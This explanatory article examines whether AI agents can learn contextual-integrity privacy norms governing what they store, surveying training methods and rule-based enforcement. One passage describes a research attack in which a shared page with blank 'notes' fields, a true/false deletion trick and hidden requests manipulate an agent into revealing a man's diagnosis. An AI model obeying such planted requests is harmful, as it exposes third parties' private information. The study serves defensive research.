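# Can AI agents learn which privacy norms govern the information they store?

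## What agents keep, and how privacy norms apply to it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools, files and other software. Examples include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks and a support agent that keeps track of a customer's case across many sessions. An agent's workspace consists of the files, messages, accounts and data stores it can read and write while it works. Much of what an agent writes outlasts the step that produced it, and this lasting information is the agent's kept state.

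AI agents tend to store information about people other than their users. An agent that sorts a manager's mail will come across illnesses, salaries, quarrels and job applications, many of them involving people who have never dealt with the agent. It needs some of this information for the current task, could use some for later tasks, and should discard some. Human colleagues follow privacy norms that they seldom state. For example, someone covering for a sick employee is told the dates of the absence but not the diagnosis. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can learn such norms.

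### Kinds of kept state

The simplest thing an agent keeps is a scratch file. An agent comparing four people's calendars, for example, saves the comparison so it can reuse it a few steps later. Unless the file is deleted, anyone with access to the folder can still open it next month. Agents also keep notes for later sessions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long job writes down its progress and remaining tasks, then reads the note at the start of the next session. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call the record of open commitments a task ledger and say its typical fault is that the agent resumes an obligation somebody has since cancelled.

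Software retrieves memory entries differently. Each entry is a short stored statement, such as a fact about a user or a preference. When a new request arrives, the software searches the entries and adds those closest in meaning to the model's input, without anyone having to ask for them or remember that they exist.

Summaries condense a long thread or many entries into a few lines that people and agents then read instead of the original. They usually omit the source of each statement, as Ding and colleagues point out, and a summary several months old can override newer evidence just because the search ranks it higher. Logs hold the raw sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Engineers read them after a fault, and some agents review them for lessons. Nobody chooses what goes into a log, so private remarks end up in it.

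Shared stores (folders, team channels, memories common to several agents) let other agents and people see one agent's notes. MetaGPT, a system whose agents post and read messages in a common pool, cannot delete or revoke a message, according to the same survey. Saved skills are procedures that an agent distils from a successful run and reuses on similar tasks. Even a skill that seems impersonal can contain personal information. For example, one distilled from arranging a particular woman's leave can include her details in its worked example. Summaries, index entries and skills made from a stored item are derived copies, and they can remain after the original is deleted.

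For each piece of information the agent therefore faces a store decision (whether to write it down), a reuse decision (whether to draw on it in a later task, and for whom) and a discard decision (when to remove it). Removal has to reach the derived copies as well. Ding and colleagues list summaries, cached prompts and embeddings, the strings of numbers by which search software indexes text. Often nobody takes these decisions on purpose. Logging software stores by default and similarity search reuses by default, while very little discards by default. Research leans the same way: of the 435 works, 269 deal with retrieving state and 200 with writing it, against 66 with forgetting it and 27 with rolling back the effects of a bad record. (One work can count under several heads.)

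### Contextual integrity

Judging any of these decisions requires an account of what privacy demands. The theory used throughout is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech developed before today's language models existed. Language model researchers have since adopted it, but *Position* (2025) argues that they have done so inadequately.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information and rejects the views that it means secrecy or a person's control over facts about herself. People lose no privacy when a tax office learns their income or a doctor learns their symptoms, because the information flows according to the norms of that part of life. Social life divides into contexts such as healthcare, education, family and commerce, each with its own purposes, roles and rules. An information-flow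 norm is a context's rule about who may pass what kind of information about whom to whom, and on what terms. A violation occurs when someone stores, uses or discloses information against the norm that applies.

A norm of this kind has five parameters. The data subject is the person the information is about, the sender shares it, and the recipient receives it. The information type is the kind of information shared, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary. The transmission principle is the terms on which it is shared, such as with consent, in confidence, with a warrant, for payment or as the law requires. Nissenbaum adds that the parties' roles matter, such as physician, teacher or friend, and that a description missing any parameter is ambiguous. Two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin support her view. Respondents paid attention to all five parameters, and different people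 could interpret an incomplete description differently.

Changing one parameter can make a proper information flow improper. In the lecture *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2025) gives the norm that schools must tell parents about their children's academic progress. If a school sent the same report to a company on the same terms, only the recipient would differ, but the flow would be improper. Getting the family's permission would change the transmission principle, which may make the flow proper again.

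Any such change creates a new information flow that needs its own justification. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies this principle to a chat with an AI system as it passes through detection, review, referral to the authorities and later use. It compares each stage with the original conversation, so that the total change is clear even when each step is small. The method suits agents well, since an email can become a memory entry, then a line in a summary, then part of an answer to someone else.

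*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that norms do not govern every possible flow of information, so the theory does not always settle whether a flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default but does not treat them as final. She judges a new practice by the interests it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context. An agent's memory is a new practice. Offices have long-standing customs about what a secretary may repeat, but few about what an agent with perfect recall, working for forty people at once, may look up.

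### Storage as a flow over time

Contextual integrity is about flows of information, which Nissenbaum defines as the passage of information from one party to another. When an agent writes a note for itself, the information stays with the agent, so no flow appears to have taken place.

A stored record can be treated as a delayed flow of information to whoever reads it later. With a shared folder, that reader is plainly someone else. With a memory entry, the reader may be the same agent that stored it, so the role in which the agent reads it matters. An agent arranging cover acts as a scheduler. When the same agent helps with pay reviews, it acts in another role under other norms, so what it reads from its memory has in effect reached a new recipient.

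*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) similarly applies the theory to lasting AI memory. When a user gives medical details to get health advice, the norms let those details flow within the health-advice context. Complying with the rules on collection and storage is necessary, but it does not excuse a later use that conflicts with the original purpose or context. The paper advises designers to keep contextual limits attached to stored information and to enforce them. Many systems instead retrieve whatever is closest in meaning to the query.

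A retention norm is an information-flow norm about whether anyone may store information, for how long and for which later uses. Limits on time and purpose, such as "until she is back" or "only for arranging cover", work as transmission principles.

Nissenbaum and her collaborators treat storage this way only in part. Nissenbaum says that ten people who each see the contents of a shopping cart on ten occasions differ, in privacy terms, from one party who records and stores that information. The fullest discussion is in Benthall's *Context, Causality, and Information Flow* (2018), in a chapter on the theory's use in computer science written with Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum. They find that rules about the timing of flows fit comfortably as transmission principles, but that reading, writing and deleting data stretch the idea of flow so far that it may need a companion idea of "stock". They also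 concede that the theory as it then stood did not recognise that merely holding data can threaten privacy, and they were considering a concept of "exposure" to fill the gap.

Purpose limits are also unsettled. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a sixth parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". Her reason was company takeovers, in which a buyer acquires data that norms might forbid the two firms to exchange. An agent's memory is similar in that the record stays where it is while the task changes.

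So treating storage as a delayed flow extends the theory, although it uses the theory's own concepts. Its weakness is that a record nobody opens produces no second flow, yet a thief or a new owner could read it tomorrow. The best reply is probably to attach the limit to the first flow. If someone discloses a fact on the understanding that it will be deleted once the job is done, then keeping it longer breaks the terms, whether or not anyone looks at it. However, nobody can check compliance at the moment of disclosure, because the norm concerns what happens afterwards. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) therefore uses a formal logic for such norms that covers future actions as well as past ones.

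### The surgery example

Suppose an employee emails her manager on 3 March to say that she is having surgery on the 17th, expects to be back on 7 April, and would like the reason for her absence to stay between the two of them. The manager forwards the email to an office agent and asks it to arrange cover. The agent finds a colleague who can do it, then writes a note on the team calendar, an entry in its long-term memory and a summary in a shared folder.

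| Record | What it may contain | Who may read it | When it should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar note | The dates of her absence and the name of the colleague covering; no reason | The whole team | No urgency: it can stay as an ordinary past entry |
| Memory entry | The dates, who covers, and that the reason is confidential | The agent, when it works for this manager on this absence | Once she is back and has taken her work over again |
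| Summary in the shared folder | Her open tasks, deadlines and contacts, with the dates of cover | The covering colleague and others on the same work | The lines about her absence on her return; the task notes can stay with the project |

These answers rest on ordinary office manners, and offices differ. In some teams everyone already knows about the operation and is signing a card.

In the shared folder, an agent could easily make the mistake of starting with "Handover notes for the period of her surgery". That line helps the reader, but it also reveals the surgery to everyone with access instead of just her manager. The mistake in the memory entry is less obvious. "Surgery on 17 March" is short, true, and useful if the hospital moves the date. In September, the manager asks the agent who should lead a project with a lot of travel, and the software searches for entries about the employee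 and retrieves the one about her surgery. The subject, the information type and even the human recipient are the same as in March, and this use would pass a test of secrecy because the manager already knew. But the transmission principle has changed, because she told her manager so that he could arrange cover, and the fact is now weighing on her prospects.

Even if the agent leaves out the word "surgery", it might later infer the operation from a three-week absence and a hospital's letter about parking. Nissenbaum holds that a fact keeps its privacy norms even when someone can derive it from harmless data. For example, heart disease does not fall under the norms for body weight just because body weight and habits point to it. An agent therefore needs to treat its own conclusions about the employee with the same care as her email.

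An agent can also discard too much. If it wrote nothing, it would keep her secret, but the colleague would get no handover. If it erased its entry on 18 March, it might not know what to do when she wrote that the operation had been postponed by a week. Even if the agent deletes the entry in April, the email stays in the manager's mailbox, where the agent can read it again.

*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) begins with a similar case, a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction. The company that hosts the assistant can observe it reading its memory, the booking service sees the time it picks, and a later session can recover the restriction from a summary. If the restriction has also shaped a revised prompt or a reusable skill, information about it can spread through those too.

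### Four senses of "learn"

Learning norms like these can refer to quite different processes, one of which is general training. Language models are trained on many examples of people keeping confidences, breaking them and complaining about it, so a model can associate surgery with discretion before anyone deploys it. What it learns this way is the same for every office that uses it.

Developers can also train a model on examples of norms, each pairing a flow of information with a verdict on whether it is acceptable. In one of Nissenbaum's survey questions, the flow is a professor sharing a student's poor attendance record with the department chair without the student's consent, and the respondent's answer is the verdict. *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms* (2016) was an early attempt to gather norms from the public's answers.

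An agent infers norms from the workspace during the task itself. It sees that the email had one addressee, that forty people can open the folder and that earlier calendar notes read only "away", and it works out a rule. Benthall describes Criado and Such's earlier agent for social networks, which inferred norms from what people posted. With some exceptions, it treated topics that members of a group rarely mentioned as inappropriate there, and it assumed that repeating something already disclosed to the group added no risk. Under that rule, one careless remark about the surgery in the team channel would permit all later ones. The agent also loses what it inferred at the end of the task unless it writes it down.

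The remaining sense is learning from a user's corrections. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with PAHF, a system in which the agent asks for clarification before it acts and takes corrections afterwards. It stores both in a memory for that user, which can affect its next action. Learning this way adds to the information the agent keeps, and that information can itself be private. A note that reads "do not tell the team about her surgery" reveals the surgery to anyone who reads it. Lin and colleagues therefore separate the aim of learning what an agent may disclose in a given setting from the aim of protecting the updates by which it learns.

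Evidence that an agent has learned privacy norms in one sense of "learn" can be poor evidence that it has learned them in another. A model that answers general questions about privacy well has learned something in training, but it may still get the norms of a particular office wrong, or fail to apply a correction it was given a week earlier.

Researchers are divided among three views. The most hopeful is that agents can learn the norms, through some mix of these processes, well enough to apply them to what they store. A stricter view is that people must write the norms as explicit rules and software outside the model must enforce them. The third is that agents have to ask the people concerned, because neither training nor rules can determine what a given person would accept.

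## The view that agents can learn the norms

The case for learning privacy norms starts with the fact that no office could write them all down. According to *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a group classes almost any behaviour as acceptable or not, but its members put few of these judgments into words. The norms differ between groups and can shift within a single run of interactions. Some are arbitrary, like dress codes and greetings, so nobody could derive them from general principles. In the surgery example, one team puts only dates on its calendar while another passes round a card. A rulebook for both would need a clause for each team, and somebody would have to revise it whenever a manager left.

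New employees learn a workplace's privacy norms without a rulebook, by watching what colleagues mention and to whom, and by noticing when a remark meets with silence. Wynn and colleagues point out that groups mostly enforce norms through signals like that silence, which seldom show which rule the offender broke. They call the ability to work out a group's norms from interaction "normative competence" and argue that AI agents need it because norms vary too much and change too fast for training data to capture.

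Language models also start with considerable social knowledge. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' predictions with the consensus of people in the United States about everyday behaviour, most of it governed only by unwritten rules. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in human judgments and GPT-5's for 91%, and several models came closer to the consensus than the vast majority of individual people did. The models made systematic errors, and the study is only indirect evidence about privacy because it covered behaviour in general. Still, its results make it plausible that ordinary text conveys many norms nobody has codified.

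The remaining problem is getting models to act on this knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) argues that models know a lot about what is private but apply it inconsistently. In a supporting experiment, Lan's team prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge, before it answered, whether sharing each personal detail fitted the context. On PrivacyLens, a test of whether agents give away sensitive details when they act, the share of its responses that leaked such details fell from 30.4% to 23.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share fell from 29.0% to 19.7%, though it also became less helpful. The prompt contained no list of norms, so the improvement must have come largely from what the models had already learned. Lan adds that limiting what an agent can see is often infeasible, because the details a task needs are in the same files as those it doesn't.

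### Norms from survey answers

Researchers first tried to learn privacy norms by asking people. Yan Shvartzshnaider and his colleagues explained in a post that The Living Library reprinted that earlier formal work had taken its norms from law, regulation and legal precedent. They wanted a quicker method because new apps and devices kept disrupting people's expectations.

In *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* (2016), Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues generated survey questions from the parameters of contextual integrity. Each question described one information flow, like the earlier example of the professor and the attendance record. More than 450 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether the flows were acceptable. privaci.info's *HCOMP Dataset* contains the 16 surveys, with 1,400 questions in total,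 and the individual responses.

Such questions mention roles instead of named people, so a verdict on one flow can become a general rule. If respondents accept the professor's disclosure, their answer applies to every professor and department chair. When a strong majority agreed on a verdict, the researchers treated it as the norm. They then encoded these norms in a formal logic so that software could check whether the norms were consistent with each other. Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues later developed a survey method that scales further, paying particular attention to smart home devices.

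This procedure learns norms but produces a list, with some of a list's weaknesses. Changing one parameter requires a new question, and the list has no verdict on a flow that nobody asked about. A majority of strangers also can't settle what one team does about a colleague's operation. Later work moved the norms from a rule base into the model itself because a trained model will produce at least some judgment on any flow it is given.

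### Scoring messages by keyword

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

GPT-4 wrote the training data, and no human judged it. The researchers combined a setting such as email or chat, a domain such as healthcare, finance or family, and one of the three transmission principles of confidentiality, proportionality and consent. GPT-4 expanded each combination into a short scenario with a task, the people involved, a list of information the task required and a list of information the principle restricted. It then filled in names and details, wrote a natural conversation around them and extracted keywords for both lists. The researchers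 used 590 of the 729 examples for training, 66 to pick the best version of each model and 73 for the final test.

The reward depends only on which keywords appear in the message:

**R = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)**

An answer that lacks the prescribed format, a reasoning part followed by the message, scores −1. To see how this works, suppose the office agent has to ask a colleague to cover during the surgery. Let the required keywords be "supplier contract", "17 March" and "7 April", and the restricted ones "surgery" and "hospital". Here are four messages the model might try:

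| Message to the colleague | Required | Restricted | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you take the supplier contract from 17 March to 7 April while she has surgery? | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Could you take the supplier contract from 17 March to 7 April while she is away? | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Could you help out for a while? | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Could you take the supplier contract from 17 March to 7 April while she recovers from her operation? | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

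The training algorithm then compares the messages by subtracting the group's average reward (0.625) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.41), which gives −0.30, +0.90, −1.51 and +0.90. Training therefore discourages the vague message most, so a model cannot do well by saying nothing. It also reinforces the message about an operation as strongly as the discreet one, because "operation" is not on the list.

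Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, criticise the method because a paraphrase of a restricted string discloses the same fact but escapes the penalty. They also found that the lists of required and restricted strings contradict each other in 37 of the 729 examples. In one hotel-booking example, "250 attendees" is on both lists. Lan concedes that the reward is coarse but defends it as simple and easy to audit.

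Although the reward is coarse, it changed the models' behaviour a good deal. The table gives the percentage of test messages that met each condition before and after training. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training sets.

| Model | No restricted keyword | Every required keyword | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 → 59.4 | 35.9 → 43.7 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
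| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 → 57.8 | 53.1 → 51.6 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |

Every model disclosed less, and most shared the required information at least as often as before. The small declines for two of the Qwen models mean little, because the test set is so small that a difference of two or three points amounts to a couple of messages. The trained 7B Qwen model beat the untrained 14B one on privacy and on the combined measure.

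These test examples came from the same generator as the training data, so PrivacyLens is the more demanding check. Its cases are longer, involve tools and have human annotations. According to Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, Mistral-7B's leak rate on PrivacyLens fell from 47.9% to 31.1% after training, and Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 52.9% to 33.9%. Mistral's helpfulness, which a judge model scores from 0 to 3, barely changed (1.78 to 1.84). Prompting alone had reduced Mistral's leak rate slightly further, to 28.8%, but it also lowered helpfulness to 1.17.

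Training did not improve Llama-3.1-8B's leakage rate, which was 18.2% before and 18.5% after. The starting rate was probably low partly because the model accomplished so little (its helpfulness score was 1.05), and a useless message has few chances to leak information. Lan reports that the rate among helpful responses fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

Lan's team gave two models specialised in step-by-step reasoning the same training, and both ended up performing worse than their ordinary counterparts. Lan suspects that specialising in science and code had left them with less everyday knowledge. If so, contextual integrity depends at least as much on knowing how people live as on reasoning.

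### Making privacy a precondition

If a model reasons in writing about whether to mention someone's surgery, that reasoning reveals the surgery, and the agent's logs may keep it. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, raise this objection to methods that add an explicit privacy analysis while the agent works. They also respond to *Context Reasoner*, in which Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning about privacy and safety compliance. Cheng and colleagues argue that good reasoning about norms does not guarantee compliant action, so they train the action itself.

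Their system divides the work among three models. A generator drafts a message, a verifier criticises it for privacy problems and a refiner writes the final version. For each training case, the generator produces four drafts, the verifier writes four critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes four final versions from each critique, giving 64 final messages. A judge model scores these messages, and each draft and critique receives the average score of the final messages produced from it. The researchers then pair high-scoring outputs with low-scoring ones and use direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes the preferred output of each pair more likely.

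The score rewards helpfulness only when a message reveals nothing sensitive. In one of the main settings, such a message scores 0.3 + 0.7H², where H is its helpfulness from 0 to 1. A message that reveals anything sensitive scores −(√L + H²), with a floor of −1, where L is the share of sensitive items it reveals. Helpfulness therefore counts against a message that leaks, so a model cannot raise its score by disclosing a little to be more helpful.

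Suppose the earlier example of four messages about cover has two sensitive items, and the three detailed messages are fully helpful. The message that names the surgery reveals half of the items, so √0.5 + 1 is 1.71 and the floor sets the score at −1. The discreet message scores 1. The vague message still scores 0.3, even with no helpfulness. Because the judge evaluates meaning, it should also detect the disclosure in the message that says "operation" and score it −1.

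The keyword reward therefore scores naming the surgery to the colleague above sending a useless message (0.5 against 0), whereas PrivAct scores it much lower (−1 against 0.3). The designers decided how these options rank when they chose the formula, and no office norm determines the ranking. They can also adjust the scores. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base score for harmless messages from 0 to 0.5, average leakage for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 12.1% to 4.5%, and helpfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.64.

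They trained on 394 of PrivacyLens's 493 cases and tested on the other 99, generating ten responses to each test case. With the 0.3 setting, Mistral-7B's average leak rate fell from 20.0% to 11.4%, while helpfulness rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86. The chance of at least one leak in ten attempts fell less, from 57.6% to 46.5%. This matters because an agent that writes messages all day makes many attempts. Other models improved less than Mistral-7B. At a stricter setting, Qwen3-4B's leak rate fell from 13.9% to 11.7%, with about the same helpfulness.

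The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 12.32 percentage points, overstates what training achieved. It compares the trained Mistral system with another system that filters information through extra agents, and that system leaked more than the untrained model did.

The results also depend on which model judges them. Mistral-7B did the original scoring, and Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which its leak verdicts matched human labels 92% of the time. They repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o and describe the results as consistent. Under GPT-4o, the Mistral system's leakage again fell after training, from 28.8% to 21.0%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.47. In this case, the privacy gain came with a substantial loss of helpfulness that did not appear in Mistral-7B's scores.

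Cheng and colleagues also tried the trained models on ConfAIde, a test of whether models keep secrets in stories and meeting summaries. They report improvement for every model family, though the individual error rates are mixed. In free responses, Mistral's error rate fell from 95% to between 80% and 84%, while Qwen3-4B's rose slightly. In meeting summaries, Qwen3-4B's error rate fell from 55% to 45% for the model trained as refiner. On another test, in which an attacker pieces a secret together from harmless answers, the best variant raised the success rate from 42.4% to 46.3%.

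### Human judgments as the reward

Both methods use models to determine what is private. Tamber and colleagues object to this because they think people's judgments help define what a privacy violation is. They found that the PrivacyLens labels sometimes mark information as sensitive even though the user asked the agent to send it. In one case, a woman wants to give a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, but the labels mark her available dates, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as secret. A model trained on such labels, as PrivAct's are, learns to withhold information it should share.

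PrivacyAlign replaces these labels with human ones. Three large models generated scenarios in which an agent with a small store of memories about its user reads emails, files or customer records through tools, then sends a message or posts something. The researchers kept only scenarios in which an ordinary agent leaked private information. In one, a manager asks the agent to give the HR director only the high-level reason for an employee's absence. The records show that the employee testified against a company, received death threats and is living in a safehouse. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the safehouse and the police protection number in its message.

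For each of 1,350 scenarios, annotators compared two responses. They marked whether each one leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. In all, 599 people supplied 3,516 annotations. Two annotators of the same response agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time, about omissions 75.8%, and about which response was better 78.1%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.56 for leaks, 0.61 for preferences and only 0.12 for omissions.

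The last figure overstates how much annotators disagreed about omissions, because they marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting anything, and chance agreement is high when one answer is so common. They also saw only the two messages, not the emails or memories behind them, so they noticed an omission mainly when the other message included the missing item. Agreement about leaks is respectable, but it probably makes the task look easier than it is. Before any person saw a pair, three judge models had to agree that at least one of its messages leaked, which would have removed many borderline cases. Even so, annotators disagreed about a leak more than a fifth of the time.

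In training, the model writes four responses to each scenario, and a judge compares every pair on a scale from −2 to +2, once in each order so that position doesn't affect the result. The judge uses the human annotations for that scenario as guidance. It is a frozen copy of the model being trained, so any improvement must come from the annotations and the method rather than a stronger teacher. A response loses points if it is shorter than half the average length of the two human-annotated responses, which prevents the model from doing well by saying almost nothing.

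As an alternative, the researchers trained a reward model on the annotations so that it could score new responses without annotations. They also retrained the same base models with the keyword method of Lan and colleagues. The table shows the results, in percent, on 200 held-out scenarios.

| Model and reward | Leaked | Omitted something needed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, untrained | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
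| with keyword reward | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| with separate reward model | 27.8 | 62.4 | 26.1 |
| with annotation-guided judge | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.6 | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| with keyword reward | 42.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| with separate reward model | 46.8 | 59.3 | 18.4 |
| with annotation-guided judge | 41.2 | 48.8 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 |

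All three rewards reduced leaks, but two did so largely by making the model withhold more. The separate reward model learned only from leak labels and preferences, because omission labels were too rare for it to learn much from them, and the models trained with it omitted the most. The models trained with the annotation-guided judge did best on the combined measure, though about two-thirds of their messages still had something wrong.

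GPT-5.5 did about twice as well without any of this training, and an instruction to mind privacy raised its share of faultless messages to 70.7%. This lends some support to the view that agents can learn the norms, because it suggests that general training already teaches many of them. Tamber and colleagues tested the special training only on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much it would add to a large model.

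The gains carried over to tests outside the training data. On PrivacyLens, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3% and its helpfulness rose from 1.91 to 2.06. The two Qwen models improved by only about two points on leakage but became clearly more helpful. On CIMemories, which tests how a model uses stored facts about a user, Nemotron's violations fell from 33.4% to 25.4% and its completeness, the share of needed information it supplied, rose from 32.6% to 35.6%. Violations fell by 6.4 points for Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 for Qwen3-4B. Tamber and colleagues treat these figures only as supporting evidence because models wrote the labels for both tests.

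### Local norms and stored information

These methods teach widely shared norms, but the argument for learning began with local, unstated ones. Wynn and colleagues tested whether agents can learn such norms. A newcomer agent joined two established agents in debating hard exam questions. The established agents followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and answered "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. The newcomer benefited from learning the norm because the others' reasoning helped it answer correctly.

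Newcomers with only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model. Adding a component that only inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably, though the results varied with the type of norm and the model. Newcomers also copied habits that nobody enforced. When the established agents used a required symbol along with some meaningless verbal tics, the newcomer adopted both, and often kept using the tics even when it lost points for them. In an office, such an agent might see that calendar notes contain only the word "away" and that their author always writes in capitals, and treat both as rules.

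The experiment used arbitrary norms so that models could not rely on their training data. Most privacy norms have reasons behind them, and a model that knows why people keep a diagnosis quiet needs fewer clues than one guessing at an arbitrary norm. The result therefore does not show that agents cannot learn an office's privacy norms, but it does weaken the analogy with the new employee, who can usually tell a rule from a colleague's quirk.

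The other gap is that none of the training methods rewards or penalizes an agent for writing a memory entry, leaving one unwritten or deleting one. Lan and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Tamber and colleagues all score the message an agent sends at the end of a task. PrivacyAlign comes closest to covering stored information, since its agents draw on five to ten stored facts and must decide which to reuse in a message. But those facts describe the user instead of third parties like the employee in the surgery example, and the tools the agent uses before its final message can only read. A model trained with these methods could learn to keep the surgery out of every message and still save it in memory, where the next agent will find it.

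Those who favour learning can answer that local norms and storage require different training data, not a different approach. Lan proposes replacing the lists of required and restricted information for each organisation and updating them as norms change, and argues that even partial adherence to contextual integrity makes agents more trustworthy. If a memory entry is a message to a later reader, a model that has learned what to tell a colleague has learned much of what to write in a shared folder. Training on messages also improved the use of stored facts on CIMemories, which gives this some support.

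The reply works best where the later reader is known. An annotator can judge a message to the HR director because the recipient is known, but nobody can say in advance which task will retrieve a memory entry months later. PrivAct's method of scoring a draft by what is later produced from it suggests a way around this problem. A trainer could simulate months of later tasks and score each entry by the messages that drew on it. However, the agent would receive no penalty for an entry that no simulated task retrieved, so it would have no reason to delete that entry.

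## The view that the norms must be written down and enforced

A written rule can require an agent to delete what it no longer needs. Suppose the employee in the surgery example asks what will happen to the reason she gave for her absence. If her company has a rule that the agent deletes its entry within a day of her return, she can read the rule beforehand and complain later if the entry is still there. If the company relies on a well-trained model instead, the most it can offer her is an average leak rate, which doesn't commit anyone to anything in her case.

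Supporters of written norms see a retention norm as a commitment that the people it affects and outside auditors must be able to inspect. Neither group can read a learned norm, even if it is accurate. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore calls for deterministic guarantees, under which the same labels always lead to the same decision. Under this proposal, memory writes, search results and tool outputs carry labels, and software blocks information from moving from a sensitive source to a less trusted destination unless someone lifts the restriction in a way that auditors can trace. The paper argues that without compulsory labels, a system cannot tell one user's preferences from a group's sensitive material, so information leaks between sessions by default.

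A model's judgment can also be manipulated, even when its instructions are strict. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, attacked an agent whose prompt set a fixed procedure for handling requests for information. The agent had to check who was asking, ask the person concerned and wait for a direct reply. In one scenario, the agent knows a man's mental health diagnosis and his ex-wife wants it. Without asking for the diagnosis, she shares a page with a blank section for the agent's "professional notes", and the agent fills it in. In a second version, she lists true and false statements about him and asks the agent to delete the false ones, revealing that the rest are true. In a third, she emails to ask for the one-word reply "completed", while a shared page contains the request for details. Across 105 scenarios, these attacks extracted 52.2%, 75.6% and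 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively. Earlier attacks, which the procedure's designers had anticipated, extracted at most 3.0%.

That procedure was already a written rule, but it failed because the model had to recognise a request for information before the procedure could start, and the attacker controlled what the request looked like. This view therefore also holds that software outside the model must enforce the norms.

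The rule also has to be attached early. Ding and colleagues point out that stored information can authorise later actions: a cached credential keeps granting access after the user meant it to lapse, and a stored preference silently fills in a tool's settings. By then the agent has the record but not the circumstances behind it. They want each record to carry its authority (what permits it to influence an action), its scope (which users, tasks and times it is for) and its provenance (where it came from). Summarising or moving the record must not widen that scope. In the surgery example, the terms "in confidence, to arrange cover, until she is back" are easy to write down on 3 March, when they are in the email, but in September somebody would have to reconstruct them.

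### Norms as formulas

Barth and colleagues worked out how to write the norms of contextual integrity so that software can check them. A norm can specify what must happen before or after a flow, as well as the flow's parameters. Positive norms permit flows and negative norms restrict them. A flow is appropriate if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm.

If a stored record counts as a message to a later reader, a norm for the memory entry in the surgery example could look like this:

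**□ [ write(agent, m) ∧ contains(m, employee, absence) → ¬contains(m, employee, reason) ∧ ( coverOnly(m) U delete(agent, m) ) ]**

The box means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The formula means that whenever the agent writes a record m about the employee's absence, m must leave out the reason, and the agent may use m only for arranging cover until it deletes m. The "until" also requires the agent to delete m eventually. This is a negative norm, so the company would also need a positive norm permitting the agent to write such records.

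When norms are written this way, standard algorithms can determine whether an action complies, what it obliges someone to do later, and how a company's policy relates to a legal standard. Barth and colleagues found that the logic could express many of the privacy rules in US laws on health records, children's online data and financial services. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the original work could express norms with variables standing for any person or message, but could enforce only a simpler logic without variables. Researchers later developed richer logics that software can enforce, including one that can state time limits.

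An agent that still has the entry in December hasn't yet broken the formula above, because it could still delete the entry later. Software can detect a violation only if the norm sets a deadline, such as one day after the employee's return.

A harder problem is telling whether a record "contains" the reason, even in a paraphrase. The formula works only if this can be done, and every design below has to deal with it somehow.

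### What European law requires

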